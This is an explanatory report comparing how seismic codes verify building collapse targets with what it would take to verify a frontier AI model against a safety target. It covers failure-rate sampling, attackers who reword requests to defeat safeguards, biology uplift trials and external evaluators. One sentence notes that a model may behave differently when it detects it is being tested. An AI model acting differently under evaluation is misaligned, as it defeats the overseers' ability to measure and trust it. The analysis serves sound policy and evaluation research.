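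Performance-based design is an alternative to following prescriptive rules, and codes allowed it long before Vision 2000. Nearly every American building code of the past century has let officials approve an unconventional design on evidence that it would perform adequately. Reinforced concrete, welding and high-strength steel all entered practice this way, because codes based on past damage had no rules for materials that had not yet been through an earthquake. Under the current version, in Section 104 of the International Building Code, a model code that states and cities adopt, the applicant must satisfy the official that the building will protect the public as well as one that follows the prescriptive rules.

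That comparison was hard to make while the prescriptive rules had no stated level of safety. Speicher and Harris explain in *The Long Road* that the 2016 edition of ASCE 7 requires reliability generally consistent with the targets that the prescriptive route is meant to achieve. Earlier practice was looser, and many officials accepted a standard pair of objectives from ASCE 41, Life Safety in the design earthquake and Collapse Prevention in the maximum considered earthquake, as equivalent to the code. According to *Modern Steel Construction*, FEMA 273 had used that pair as a practical compromise for old buildings, intended to be slightly inferior to the code.

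The two routes can also give different results for the same building. Speicher and Harris of NIST describe a study in which researchers designed steel buildings of 4, 8 and 16 storeys to the prescriptive rules and then assessed them with ASCE 41. In several cases, one type of frame did not pass ASCE 41's most detailed analysis. A follow-up study estimated the probability of collapse for that type and found that the designs met the code's target. The ASCE 41 method was too strict for these buildings, at least in the 2006 edition the researchers used. It assesses individual components, whereas the collapse target applies to the whole building.

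Some projects use both prescriptive rules and performance objectives. The engineers of a 12-storey hospital tower in Everett, Washington, first designed its steel frame to the prescriptive rules for essential facilities. Their analysis then showed that the frame could use about 200 fewer tons of steel and still meet the goal of immediate occupancy after the design earthquake, though this saving depended on the analysis being right.

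The alternative route is best known for its use in tall buildings. Criteria from the Pacific Earthquake Engineering Research Center, a university research consortium, require a tower to remain nearly undamaged in shaking that recurs about every 43 years. The designer must also simulate, moment by moment, how the tower would respond to the maximum considered earthquake and show a substantial margin against collapse.

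Few building officials could judge such a simulation unaided, so approval relies heavily on peer review, in which independent experts examine the design. According to ENR's *Skyscraper Performance-Design Anxiety Is Turning Into Cautious Optimism*, getting approval in California had long been risky, slow and stressful but was becoming less so. It also reports that performance-based towers of 240 feet and above can be cheaper, faster to build and of higher quality than prescriptive ones. Analysis and review make up a smaller share of the cost of a large tower than of a small block of flats.

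### What engineers objected to

The move towards performance objectives was contentious, and Poland wrote decades after it began that it still was. Some engineers valued the existing codes for their simplicity and thought they gave expert designers enough guidance. Poland replied that clients cannot invest wisely, and communities cannot plan, unless engineers declare what performance to expect. This explains why a declared objective is useful, but checking that a design meets it still takes effort, which helps to explain why the prescriptive route survives.

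Other engineers argued that the whole process was too uncertain for anyone to declare a building's performance in advance. Hamburger and colleagues partly concede this, writing that the reliability of the ASCE 41 procedures is undefined. Holmes had written in *A Vision for a Complete Performance-Based Earthquake Engineering System* that the field's main need was a reliable verification procedure agreed by consensus.

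FEMA responded by funding a ten-year project to build a new method, FEMA P-58. At an early workshop, investors, insurers and lenders told the developers that labels such as Life Safety were of little use for investment decisions. They wanted estimates of deaths, repair costs and lost occupancy, and honesty about how certain those estimates were. The method therefore gives a range of possible losses and their probabilities, so an engineer can tell an owner both what to expect and how uncertain the prediction is. The probabilities are only as good as the data and models behind them.

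Many engineers also feared that lawsuits would put them out of business if they promised a level of performance and a building fell short of it in an earthquake. Poland suspects they also had an unspoken wish to be protected by the code. He answers that courts judge engineers against the state of practice, which consensus standards such as ASCE 41 define. An engineer who follows the standard therefore has some protection even if the building performs worse than predicted, though the owner still bears the loss if the method was wrong. This makes the performance route more prescriptive than it first appears, because engineers are free to choose the structure but have good legal reasons to verify it by the standard method.

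### A target for recovery time

The latest objective under development is functional recovery, which is how quickly a building returns to use after an earthquake. Congress asked for work on it, and FEMA and NIST published recommendations in 2021. In October 2024, 48 experts met to review a table of target recovery times for different services. *Advancing Functional Recovery Performance Targets* (Arendt, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes the goals as still in development.

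Engineers can already simulate how long a particular building would be out of use, but NIST says typical project budgets do not cover the extra analysis. Its researchers are running simulations on a large set of model buildings to derive prescriptive rules that should achieve the recovery targets, which designers could then follow without repeating the simulations. *Seismic design for functional recovery performance* (Molina Hutt, 2025) reports that the committee drafting the next edition of the recommended national provisions similarly includes both target times and prescriptive requirements in its functional recovery work.

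Any such rules are still years from binding most builders. The 2024 International Building Code draws on the 2022 edition of ASCE 7, and NAHB's *2027 Building Codes Finalized* (2026) reports that voting on the 2027 edition of the code is over. Work on the 2026 national provisions is winding down, according to AWC's *Shaping Seismic and Wind Design Criteria*. Those provisions are expected to reach the 2028 edition of ASCE 7 and then the 2030 building code, according to EERI's *2026 NEHRP Recommended Seismic Provisions*, and states and cities would still have to adopt that code.

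## How do engineers show that a building meets a collapse target?

An ordinary American building should have at most a 10% chance of partial or total collapse in the maximum considered earthquake. Engineers check this with computer models, since they can't shake finished buildings until they fall down. They subject the models to recorded earthquakes, scaled up until the models collapse, and then allow for possible errors in the models. Researchers usually do this once for a whole type of structure, and engineers who later design individual buildings rely on the result.

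### How the two risk figures connect

The 10% figure assumes that the maximum considered earthquake has struck. The codes also set a target for the chance that a building will collapse during its life, which may matter more to the people who live in it. NEHRP's *New "Risk-Targeted" Seismic Maps Introduced into Building Codes* (2012), a bulletin from the federal earthquake programme, gives this target as about 1% over an assumed life of 50 years.

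To get from one figure to the other, engineers add up the chances of collapse across all strengths of shaking. Suppose a site has a 2% chance, over 50 years, of shaking at least as strong as the maximum considered earthquake. Taking 10% of that gives only 0.2%, which is too low because a building is much more likely to collapse in shaking well above the maximum considered earthquake. It also has a small chance of collapsing in weaker shaking, which is more common. The table adds up these chances for an imaginary site where doubling the strength of the shaking cuts its likelihood to a quarter.

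| Strongest shaking in 50 years, relative to the maximum considered earthquake | Chance of this shaking | Average chance of collapse in it | Contribution to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than half as strong | 92% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Half as strong to equally strong | 6% | 3% | 0.18% |
| Equally strong to twice as strong | 1.5% | 21% | 0.32% |
| More than twice as strong | 0.5% | 70% | 0.35% |

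The total is about 0.9%. Despite its name, the maximum considered earthquake can be exceeded at a site, and about 40% of the risk in this example comes from shaking more than twice as strong.

Luco, Ellingwood and colleagues (2007), in *Risk-Targeted versus Current Seismic Design Maps for the Conterminous United States*, did the same sum for real places. They used hazard curves from the US Geological Survey (USGS), which give the yearly chance that shaking at a site will exceed each possible strength. In place of four rows, the calculation covers every strength at which the building might collapse:

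P(collapse in a year) = ∫ P(shaking > c) × f(c) dc

Here c is a possible limit on the shaking the building can survive, and f(c) is the relative likelihood that c is its true limit.

At the time, the maps for most of the country showed the shaking with a 2% chance of being exceeded in 50 years. Luco and colleagues found that a building designed to those maps had a 1.1% chance of collapse over 50 years at a site in the San Francisco Bay Area and 0.7% near Memphis. The mapped shaking was similar at the two sites (1.38 and 1.29 times gravity), but the odds of stronger and weaker shaking differed. Bringing both risks to 1% meant raising the mapped figure to 1.44 in the Bay Area and lowering it to 1.04 near Memphis.

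ASCE 7 adopted maps of this kind in 2010, and the International Building Code followed in 2012. At most sites, mapmakers now assume that a building designed for the mapped shaking has a 10% chance of collapsing if that shaking occurs. They then adjust the level of shaking until its risk of collapse over 50 years meets the 1% target.

Both targets largely reflect what codes were already achieving. Luco and colleagues chose 1% partly because it was roughly the average risk in the western United States under the old maps, and the 10% figure drew on simulations of buildings that complied with the code. The commentary to the 2016 edition of ASCE 7, as reproduced by the software company ideCAD, calls its collapse probabilities "notional values" that neither experience nor in-depth analysis has validated. Existing practice gave the committees a figure that most buildings could meet, but it did not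 establish whether 1% is the right amount of risk.

The maps also depart from the 1% target near the most active faults, where they cap the design shaking at a level based on the earthquakes expected from each known fault. The caps kept design requirements in coastal California close to what they had been. Luco, Liu and Rukstales (2017), in *A Risk-Targeted Alternative to Deterministic Capping of Maximum Considered Earthquake Ground Motion*, calculated the chance of collapse under the 2015 national provisions. In the capped areas, where 11 to 12 million people live, it was typically 2% to 3% over 50 years and reached 9.5% in places. Stewart, Luco and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-targeted alternatives to deterministic ground motion caps in U.S. seismic provisions*, describe two ways to phase out the caps. One would have modestly raised the accepted risk across the country, and the other would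 have explicitly set a higher risk target near California's most active faults. The 2020 provisions included neither.

### Shaking models until they collapse

All of these calculations need an estimate of how much shaking a building can survive. The standard method is FEMA P-695, published in 2009. Its original purpose was to check R, the number by which the prescriptive rules divide the design force to allow for ductility. A higher R makes a building cheaper and weaker. According to *Quantification of Building Seismic Performance Factors*, a summary by the Applied Technology Council, which developed the method for FEMA, engineers had set R since 1978 largely by judgement and by comparison with the systems then in use. Meanwhile, developers kept asking code committees to accept new structural systems.

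Speicher, Dukes and Wong (2020), in *Collapse Risk of Steel Special Moment Frames per FEMA P695*, applied the method at NIST to six steel frames. One of their eight-storey frames shows how it works:

1. The engineers choose model buildings that cover the range of heights and layouts in which people will use the system, and design each one to the prescriptive rules. NIST's set had two designs each at 4, 8 and 16 storeys.
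2. They build a computer model of each design in which beams, columns and joints can bend permanently, weaken and fail. Laboratory tests on similar parts supply the numbers.
3. They shake the model with 44 records of real ground motion, taken in pairs from 22 recordings at least 10 kilometres from the fault. They run each record again and again at increasing strength until the model collapses. NIST counted a collapse when any storey leaned sideways by 7.5% of its height, or when the software could no longer find a solution.
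4. They find the strength of shaking at which half the records cause collapse and divide it by the maximum considered earthquake. The result is the collapse margin ratio. For the eight-storey frame, these strengths were about 0.74 and 0.51 times gravity, giving a ratio of 1.46.
5. They multiply the ratio by a correction for spectral shape, the way in which shaking spreads its energy over different frequencies. The correction here was 1.35, which raised the margin to 1.97.
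6. They compare the corrected margin with the minimum for a 10% chance of collapse, which depends on how uncertain the whole analysis is. NIST's minimum was 1.96, so the frame passed by 0.01.

The correction in the fifth step compensates for a flaw in scaling. Very rare, strong shaking tends to peak near particular frequencies, while an ordinary record that engineers have scaled up is strong over a wider range. A damaged building becomes less stiff and sways more slowly, which in real shaking often moves it away from the peak. A scaled-up record continues to shake it hard, so the simulations overstate the danger. The correction raised the margins of NIST's six frames by 35% to 48%, and without it four of the six would have fallen short of 1.96.

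### How uncertainty sets the required margin

A margin of 1.97 means that the shaking needed to collapse the frame in half of cases is almost twice the maximum considered earthquake. To turn this into a probability, engineers assume that the logarithm of the building's collapse strength follows a bell curve:

P = Φ(−ln(margin) ÷ β)

P is the chance of collapse in the maximum considered earthquake, ln is the natural logarithm, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. β measures how widely the building's true strength might be spread around the estimate.

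If a building has a margin of 2.16, the natural logarithm of that margin is 0.77. When β is 0.6, dividing 0.77 by β gives 1.28. About 10% of a bell curve lies more than 1.28 standard deviations below its centre, so the building has about a 10% chance of collapse and just passes. When β is 0.8, the division gives 0.96 and the chance of collapse rises to about 17%. The building would then need a margin of about 2.79 to pass, even though neither the building nor the simulation has changed.

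| β | Chance of collapse with a margin of 2.16 | Margin needed for a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3% | 1.67 |
| 0.6 | 10% | 2.16 |
| 0.8 | 17% | 2.79 |

Experts choose β, mostly by judgement. It has four parts. The first reflects the fact that two earthquakes of the same nominal strength can affect a building differently. NIST used 0.40 for this, a fixed value that P-695 recommends for structures like these. The other three cover possible weaknesses in the design rules, the laboratory data and the computer model. For each, the engineers rate how complete the evidence is and how much confidence they have in it, and the rating corresponds to a number. Speicher and colleagues rated all three "good", which is worth 0.20. They then combined the parts by adding the squares and taking the square root:

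β = √(0.40² + 0.20² + 0.20² + 0.20²) = 0.53

If they had rated just one of the three slightly worse, at 0.30, β would have been 0.57, the required margin would have been about 2.09, and the eight-storey frame would have failed.

This is still better than leaving uncertainty out, because it gives companies a financial reason to improve their evidence. A company that proposes a new system with limited test data gets a larger β and has to show a larger margin, which usually means a stronger and more expensive building. It can reduce the required margin by paying for more tests or better models. It also has an obvious motive to rate its own evidence generously, so P-695 requires an independent peer review panel to approve the work before the authorities consider it.

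β has much less effect on the national maps. Luco and colleagues used 0.8 in 2007, and Luco (2015), in *New USGS Hazard Models & the NEHRP Design Maps*, reports a change to 0.6. The earlier paper had already tried values from 0.6 to 1.0 and found that the maps barely moved overall. The mapmakers start by assuming a 10% chance of collapse in the mapped shaking, so β only affects the risk at other strengths. In P-695, the simulations locate the strength at which half the records cause collapse, and engineers rely on β to work out how far below it the 10% point lies.

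The maps rely on one generic collapse curve for every location. *Modifications to risk-targeted seismic design maps for subduction and near-fault hazards* (2015) reports that this may understate the risk where the geology differs greatly from the conditions the curve is based on.

### When two methods disagree

In an early trial of P-695, working groups from outside the original project applied it to masonry walls, concrete walls and several kinds of steel frame (Kircher, Deierlein and colleagues, 2010, *Evaluation of the FEMA P-695 Methodology for Quantification of Building Seismic Performance*). With certain exceptions, the systems that codes already allowed met the collapse target, which gave code writers some reassurance.

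NIST's six frames provided a harder check, because four of them had already failed ASCE 41's most detailed analysis. One possible reason, according to STRUCTURE magazine (2021), was that the designs fell short of the intent of ASCE 7. But all six passed P-695, with corrected margins between 1.97 and 3.22, so Speicher and colleagues attributed the failures to ASCE 41 rather than the designs.

The evidence for that is good but imperfect, because the two assessments used different models as well as different criteria. The ASCE 41 models used that standard's default values, under which a joint loses strength abruptly after its peak. For P-695, the researchers used equations fitted to a database of experiments. Under these equations strength declines more gradually, and the models withstood stronger shaking. Part of the disagreement therefore came from different assumptions about how steel joints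 lose strength.

The researchers also tested how much such assumptions mattered. Changing the deformation properties of the beam joints by 30% in either direction made little difference. Replacing all the joints with a simpler model, which neither hardens nor weakens after it yields, lowered the collapse margins by up to about 15%. This didn't change the pass-or-fail result for most of the frames they tried it on, but the eight-storey frame that had passed by 0.01 failed when its margin dropped to about 1.75.

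P-695 partly allows for this. It applies the 10% limit to the average of a group of model buildings and accepts up to 20% for any one of them. At NIST's value of β, the 20% limit requires a margin of only 1.56, which the eight-storey frame meets with either model. A pass is therefore better evidence about the group than about any one building, and an owner should not take 10% as the precise risk to a particular building.

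### Short buildings and the real record

Researchers can also compare the simulations with what happens in earthquakes. For years, collapse studies predicted that stiff, low buildings, which sway back and forth in under half a second, were more likely to collapse than taller ones, but real earthquakes did not show this pattern. The Applied Technology Council's *Report Highlights*, which summarises the FEMA P-2139 studies of this mismatch, says that modern short buildings have generally collapsed at rates far below 10%.

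The models were at fault. Many left out parts of the building that engineers do not count on in an earthquake but that help to hold it up. This mattered most for timber buildings, where the strength of these parts had a large effect on the predicted risk. Some simplified models also used an unrealistic limit for collapse, based on how far a building had moved beyond the point of yielding rather than on how far its storeys were leaning. With better models and more typical buildings, the trend reversed, and the predicted risk fell as buildings became shorter and stiffer.

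P-695 had been in use for years while models of this kind overestimated the collapse risk of some of the most common buildings in the country. Researchers knew to look for the error because many short buildings had survived strong earthquakes. If the models had underestimated the risk instead, it might have taken a disaster to reveal the error. P-2139 also found that much of the laboratory data stops short of the deformations at which buildings collapse, so in that range the models extrapolate beyond what anyone has measured.

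### Where the shaking is strongest

The same studies found signs of a problem where shaking is strongest, and FEMA commissioned a larger investigation. FEMA's *Improving Performance of Buildings in Very High-Seismic Regions* (2024), known as FEMA P-2343, covers about 800 models of four common systems: timber walls, two kinds of steel frame and concrete walls. In all four, the risk of collapse rose with the strength of the maximum considered earthquake and exceeded 10% in very high-seismic regions, even though the designs complied with the code.

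The main cause was the limit on how far a building can lean before it collapses. One type of braced steel frame, for example, reaches the point of collapse when a storey leans by about 9.5% to 10% of its height, however strong the frame is. Stronger shaking makes the building lean further, and the added strength that the code requires for such shaking is not enough to keep it within that limit. The team had first suspected overstrength, which is the strength that buildings have beyond what the code requires.

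FEMA defines very high-seismic regions as places where the shaking exceeds the strongest level at which P-695 requires a new system to be tested, which for short buildings is 1.5 times gravity. These regions have about 42.9 million residents and 11% of the country's buildings. The code let builders use new systems there, even though developers did not have to show that the systems met the collapse target under such strong shaking.

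This may compound the effect of the caps on the maps. The calculation that put the 50-year collapse risk near active faults at 2% to 3% or more assumed a 10% chance of collapse in the mapped shaking. If the real chance near those faults is higher, the 50-year risk is higher too.

The finding is a prediction from simplified models, which the researchers used so that they could run so many cases. Most of the models represented plausible designs that nobody had drawn up. FEMA recommends further work with detailed models and re-examining P-695's spectral-shape correction and earthquake records. It also suggests raising the required strength faster than the shaking increases, because making structures able to lean further would be much harder. In FEMA's view, if code committees leave the rules unchanged, they will in effect have accepted a higher risk of collapse for these regions.

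### What the method needs and what it costs

All of this work depends on a lot of shared knowledge. Engineers understand the physics of a swaying building well enough for a model to predict behaviour that nobody has observed in that building. Decades of laboratory tests show how beams and joints weaken. Instruments have recorded ground motion in many large earthquakes, and every applicant under P-695 tests against the same 44 records. The USGS maps estimate how often each strength of shaking will occur, using research on faults, past earthquakes and how shaking travels. Any similar proof for a frontier AI model would need a substitute for each of these.

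Even with that knowledge, the analysis takes a lot of computing and time. Testing a single building against each of the 44 records at ten strengths takes 440 simulations. Speicher and colleagues used a national supercomputing network as well as NIST's own machines, and chose two-dimensional models because three-dimensional ones would have taken too much computing. According to NIST's *Collapse Assessment of Buildings under Seismic Loading*, the project grew out of an earlier multi-year study of the same buildings. FEMA began its investigation of very high-seismic regions in 2019 and published it in 2024.

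Most builders never pay these costs directly. When a new system passes, its R value goes into a table in the code. An engineer designing an ordinary office block looks up that value and follows the prescribed details. The collapse target therefore applies to most buildings indirectly, through a prescriptive requirement that simulations helped to set.

This arrangement doesn't cover very tall buildings. P-695 applies only to structures that take up to four seconds to sway back and forth. The Applied Technology Council's *Erratum* (2010) equates that limit to about 20 to 30 storeys for frames like NIST's and 30 to 40 for braced ones. A developer who chooses the performance route for a taller tower has to pay for simulations and peer review of that one building.

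## What would it take to show that a frontier AI model meets a safety target?

A developer can show that its model passed a test, and roughly how often the model fails on tasks like those in the test. Nobody can yet show that a frontier model keeps the chance of a catastrophe below a stated figure, as engineers try to show for the chance that a building collapses. How close a developer could come to showing that depends on what the target limits.

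A target could limit the risk of real-world harm, such as the yearly chance that a model contributes to an attack that kills a thousand people. This risk is what the public cares about, but it depends partly on things no developer controls, including how many people want to carry out such an attack and how well society has prepared for one.

A target could instead limit a dangerous capability, for example by barring the release of any model that helps novices make a virus. A developer can test for a capability before release, but the result doesn't show how much harm will follow, because a very capable model may do little damage behind strong safeguards.

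A target could also limit how often safeguards fail, for example by capping the share of requests for weapons instructions that a model answers. This is the easiest of the three to state as a number and measure by sampling. But a low failure rate on requests the developer wrote may be a poor guide to how often the safeguards fail when people are trying to get around them.

### Numerical limits on risk

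Regulators in several industries set risk thresholds, which limit how likely and how severe a harm may be. US aviation regulators want the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe landing to be no more than 1 in a billion per flight hour, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung report in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). For a member of the public, the UK's nuclear regulator considers a yearly risk of death from a plant unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

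Legislators would struggle to borrow a risk limit for AI from other industries, because regulators disagree widely about how likely a large accident may be. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the yearly chance they accept ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

A threshold for AI would also have to define which harms count and over what period. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months would suit the business cycle, but that would exclude harm from a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. They generally prefer to count only the risk that a model adds to what already exists. The threshold would then have to specify whether that baseline includes competitors' models. If it includes models that competitors are expected to release, each company could justify recklessness by pointing to the others.

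Even with these matters settled, someone has to estimate the risk. Suppose a government accepts a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance that a model will enable a biological attack, and analysts guess that ten groups a year would try to use the model for one and that one in ten would get past its safeguards. One group a year would then have the model's full help. To meet the target, that help could raise the group's chance of success by no more than 1 in 10,000. If a hundred groups were trying, the limit would fall to 1 in 100,000. The developer would then have to find the evaluation score that corresponds to such a small increase.

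Developers cannot do that last step reliably, and the other numbers are guesses. Koessler and colleagues point out that there is little data from past incidents and little understanding of how AI systems work and why they fail. The relevant knowledge is also divided between developers, who know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might attack and how.

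Mostly for these reasons, developers use capability thresholds instead. By 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a policy that linked levels of dangerous capability to extra safeguards. These policies focused on whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and included little about how likely that was. They resembled American building codes before 2010, which prescribed a building's strength without stating its intended chance of collapse.

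Koessler and colleagues see advantages in a risk threshold. A company that states in advance how much risk it will accept has less room to decide afterwards that its model is safe enough. A common unit, such as expected deaths, also lets it compare cyberattacks with biological weapons and spend its safety budget accordingly. But a company that must stay below a threshold has a reason to produce low estimates, and uncertain methods make this easy. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each stage of an attack to a different assessor, which makes it harder to bias the overall estimate. Regulators might still need to produce their own estimates.

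They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. For now, they think a risk estimate should inform that decision but not determine it. A law under which models passed or failed based on today's risk estimates would go further than they recommend.

### How many trials a failure rate takes

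A target for safeguards avoids the need to count terrorists. If a law said that a safeguard must fail less than once in 10,000 attempts, a developer could test it by making many attempts. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the developer needs enough trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

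n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

A safeguard that barely meets the target will usually fail this test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, twice as good as the law requires, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 600,000. A developer could reduce the gap between the required rate and the rate needed to pass reliably by running more trials and allowing a few failures. A regulator would then have to set the number of trials in advance, because otherwise a firm could keep testing until it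 passed.

A developer can easily ask a model 30,000 short questions. But some trials require a person to work in a laboratory for weeks, or a model to work alone for a day, and nobody will run 30,000 of those.

Aviation has an even stricter target of one failure per billion flight hours. Testing for this in the same way would take 3 billion flight hours, or about 340,000 years in the air. Aircraft engineers therefore calculate the risk from the failure rates of individual parts and their backups. A neural network has no comparable list of parts with known failure rates, so its developer relies much more on testing the whole system.

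### Repeated questions are not independent trials

The arithmetic holds only if the trials are independent. If a developer puts 300 requests to a model 100 times each, it has run 30,000 trials. But if the model always gives the same kind of answer to the same request, those runs provide no more information than 300 trials would, which is enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100.

Models fall somewhere between these extremes, as Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues found in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026). They tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. The researchers estimated that these five would get a whole family right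 86% of the time, on average, if asked each of its four variants four times.

Small differences between models on single tries became large when a model had to be right 16 times out of 16. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points under the stricter measure.

A model that was right 97% of the time, with errors falling at random, would get all 16 tries right only about 61% of the time. The leading models did better because their errors clustered on particular questions. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. The models answered that variant wrong in 78 of 108 tries, but gave only 11 wrong answers across the other three variants combined. A tester who used only those three would have recorded a success rate of about 97% and missed a question that most of the models got wrong.

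This is good evidence that an average score can hide unreliable behaviour. It doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in a panel had failed. The questions also tested perception and reasoning rather than safeguards, and nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images.

Each model made 3,264 tries, which limited what even a perfect score could have shown. With no errors, the test would have ruled out failure rates above about 1 in 1,100 if the tries were independent, but only those above about 1 in 180 if repeating a question never changed the result.

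Grading errors also limit what a test can show. Kelly and colleagues used one model to mark the answers and another to review the failures. The second model flagged about 3% of the failures as possibly correct, or roughly 0.3% of all tries. That error is small for comparing models, but it is 30 times the failure rate in a 1 in 10,000 target. The review also covered only answers marked wrong, so it could not find wrong answers marked correct. For a safety target, the equivalent error is marking a harmful answer as safe, which is the more dangerous mistake.

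### Trials that do not resemble real use

Even if a developer solves the problems of independence and grading, it could still test the wrong things. Suppose its 30,000 trials are all short conversations, but 1% of real use consists of long tasks in which the model works alone. If the safeguard fails in 1 in 100 of those tasks, these failures alone add up to 1 in 10,000 across all use, and the trials would miss them. Developers can reduce this problem by sampling from records of real use, but a new model has no such records, and people may use it for things that its predecessor could not do.

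People who search for weaknesses undermine the inference even more. Even if a safeguard failed purely at random once in 10,000 attempts, someone who made 10,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Unlike an earthquake, a real attacker can also look for the weakest point. Attackers change the wording of their requests, learn from each refusal and share what works, so a request that almost nobody would have sent by chance can become common.

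A more meaningful target for attacks would limit what attackers can achieve with a given amount of effort, as in the ninety-day attempt to steal a model's weights. A regulator could require that a skilled team with a set budget and full knowledge of the safeguards be unable to get prohibited help from the model. The result would apply only to attackers with similar skill and resources, but the test would measure deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards. The model may also respond differently when it can tell that it is being tested, and running more trials would not correct for this.

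### Two studies of novices, two answers

The result of a dangerous capability test can also depend on how researchers define the task. Two studies from February 2026 reached almost opposite conclusions about whether models available in mid-2025 helped novices with biology that terrorists might misuse.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Of these, 76 had the internet without AI tools, and 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers. Participants had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a virus of a type used in gene therapy, working out the methods themselves.

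Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The results are compatible with models cutting the completion rate to about 2% or raising it to about 17%. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 19% and 40%. They calculated that, at the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula, a 90% chance would have required more than 400 people in each group.

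Some results suggest that the models helped with parts of the work. At 21 of 22 steps, a larger share of the people with models got that far. About 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences, which may explain why they helped less with assembly. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, partly because more skilled users or better tools could get more out of the same models.

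The other study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), used tasks that people could do at a computer, such as troubleshooting virology experiments and designing a virus. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that both groups answered. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices were not getting everything the models could offer.

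Both studies can be right, because knowing what to do in a laboratory is different from being able to do it. The laboratory trial is closer to the harm that a law would be meant to prevent, but it was too small to rule out a substantial effect. The computer study found a clear effect on knowledge, but it does not show how many of those novices could make anything. Its 57 participants were also a small and varied group, and some had tested models before.

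A law banning models that give "significant help to novices" would therefore be hard to apply to these models, because a developer could cite the laboratory trial while a critic cited the computer tasks. The regulator would have to specify the task, the participants, the safeguards and the size of effect that counts to get consistent decisions. The performance target would then include a prescriptive requirement for the test, like the nuclear safety goals that operators must verify with an approved model.

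The laboratory trial also took more than 22,000 hours of participants' time. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model before the trial ended, and the results appeared six months later. A developer that waited for such evidence before every release would release far fewer models. If it relied on an older trial, it would be assuming that the new model was no more helpful than the last.

### Who checks the evidence?

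Someone other than the developer has to judge whether a model meets the target, and outside evaluators have only recently gained close access. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, as Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

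Those redactions can be extensive. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the published assessment. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the missing material. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers can see METR's main conclusions about risk and know that unpublished evidence supports them, but they cannot check the reasoning.

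Access doesn't always settle whether a model meets a target, either. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If that threshold had been a legal limit, an official would have had to decide whether the models had crossed it.

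Anthropic says evaluators need expertise, including an understanding of how tests can go wrong, and independence, which rules out holding shares in the company they evaluate. It had already worked with METR on several reviews of its risk reports over the previous year. It is also working with SecureBio, some of whose staff co-wrote the computer study of novices. It is in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

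The consultancy Accenture is also placing evaluators inside Anthropic, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The announcement also says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic is paying Accenture itself, although it says pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Property developers also pay for the peer review of their towers, but a building official then decides whether to approve the design. The American state laws provide no such official for evaluators at AI companies to report to.

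ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that the federal government fill that gap. It distinguishes checking whether a developer follows its safety framework from judging whether the framework is good enough. ARI would have government examiners do both at first, because it sees no healthy market of independent verifiers. The examiners would test models to find crossed thresholds that the company ignored, and inspect the company's practices to find tests that it never ran.

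This would require dedicated funding and special hiring powers. ARI thinks government could maintain the necessary expertise but probably could not continuously examine every developer and every kind of risk. ARI would eventually let accredited private verifiers do some of the compliance checks, while officials would still judge adequacy. Government institutes already contribute in a smaller way by supplying shared tools. For example, Zhang and colleagues ran many of their model-only tests on Inspect, evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute.

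### What building engineers have that AI evaluators lack

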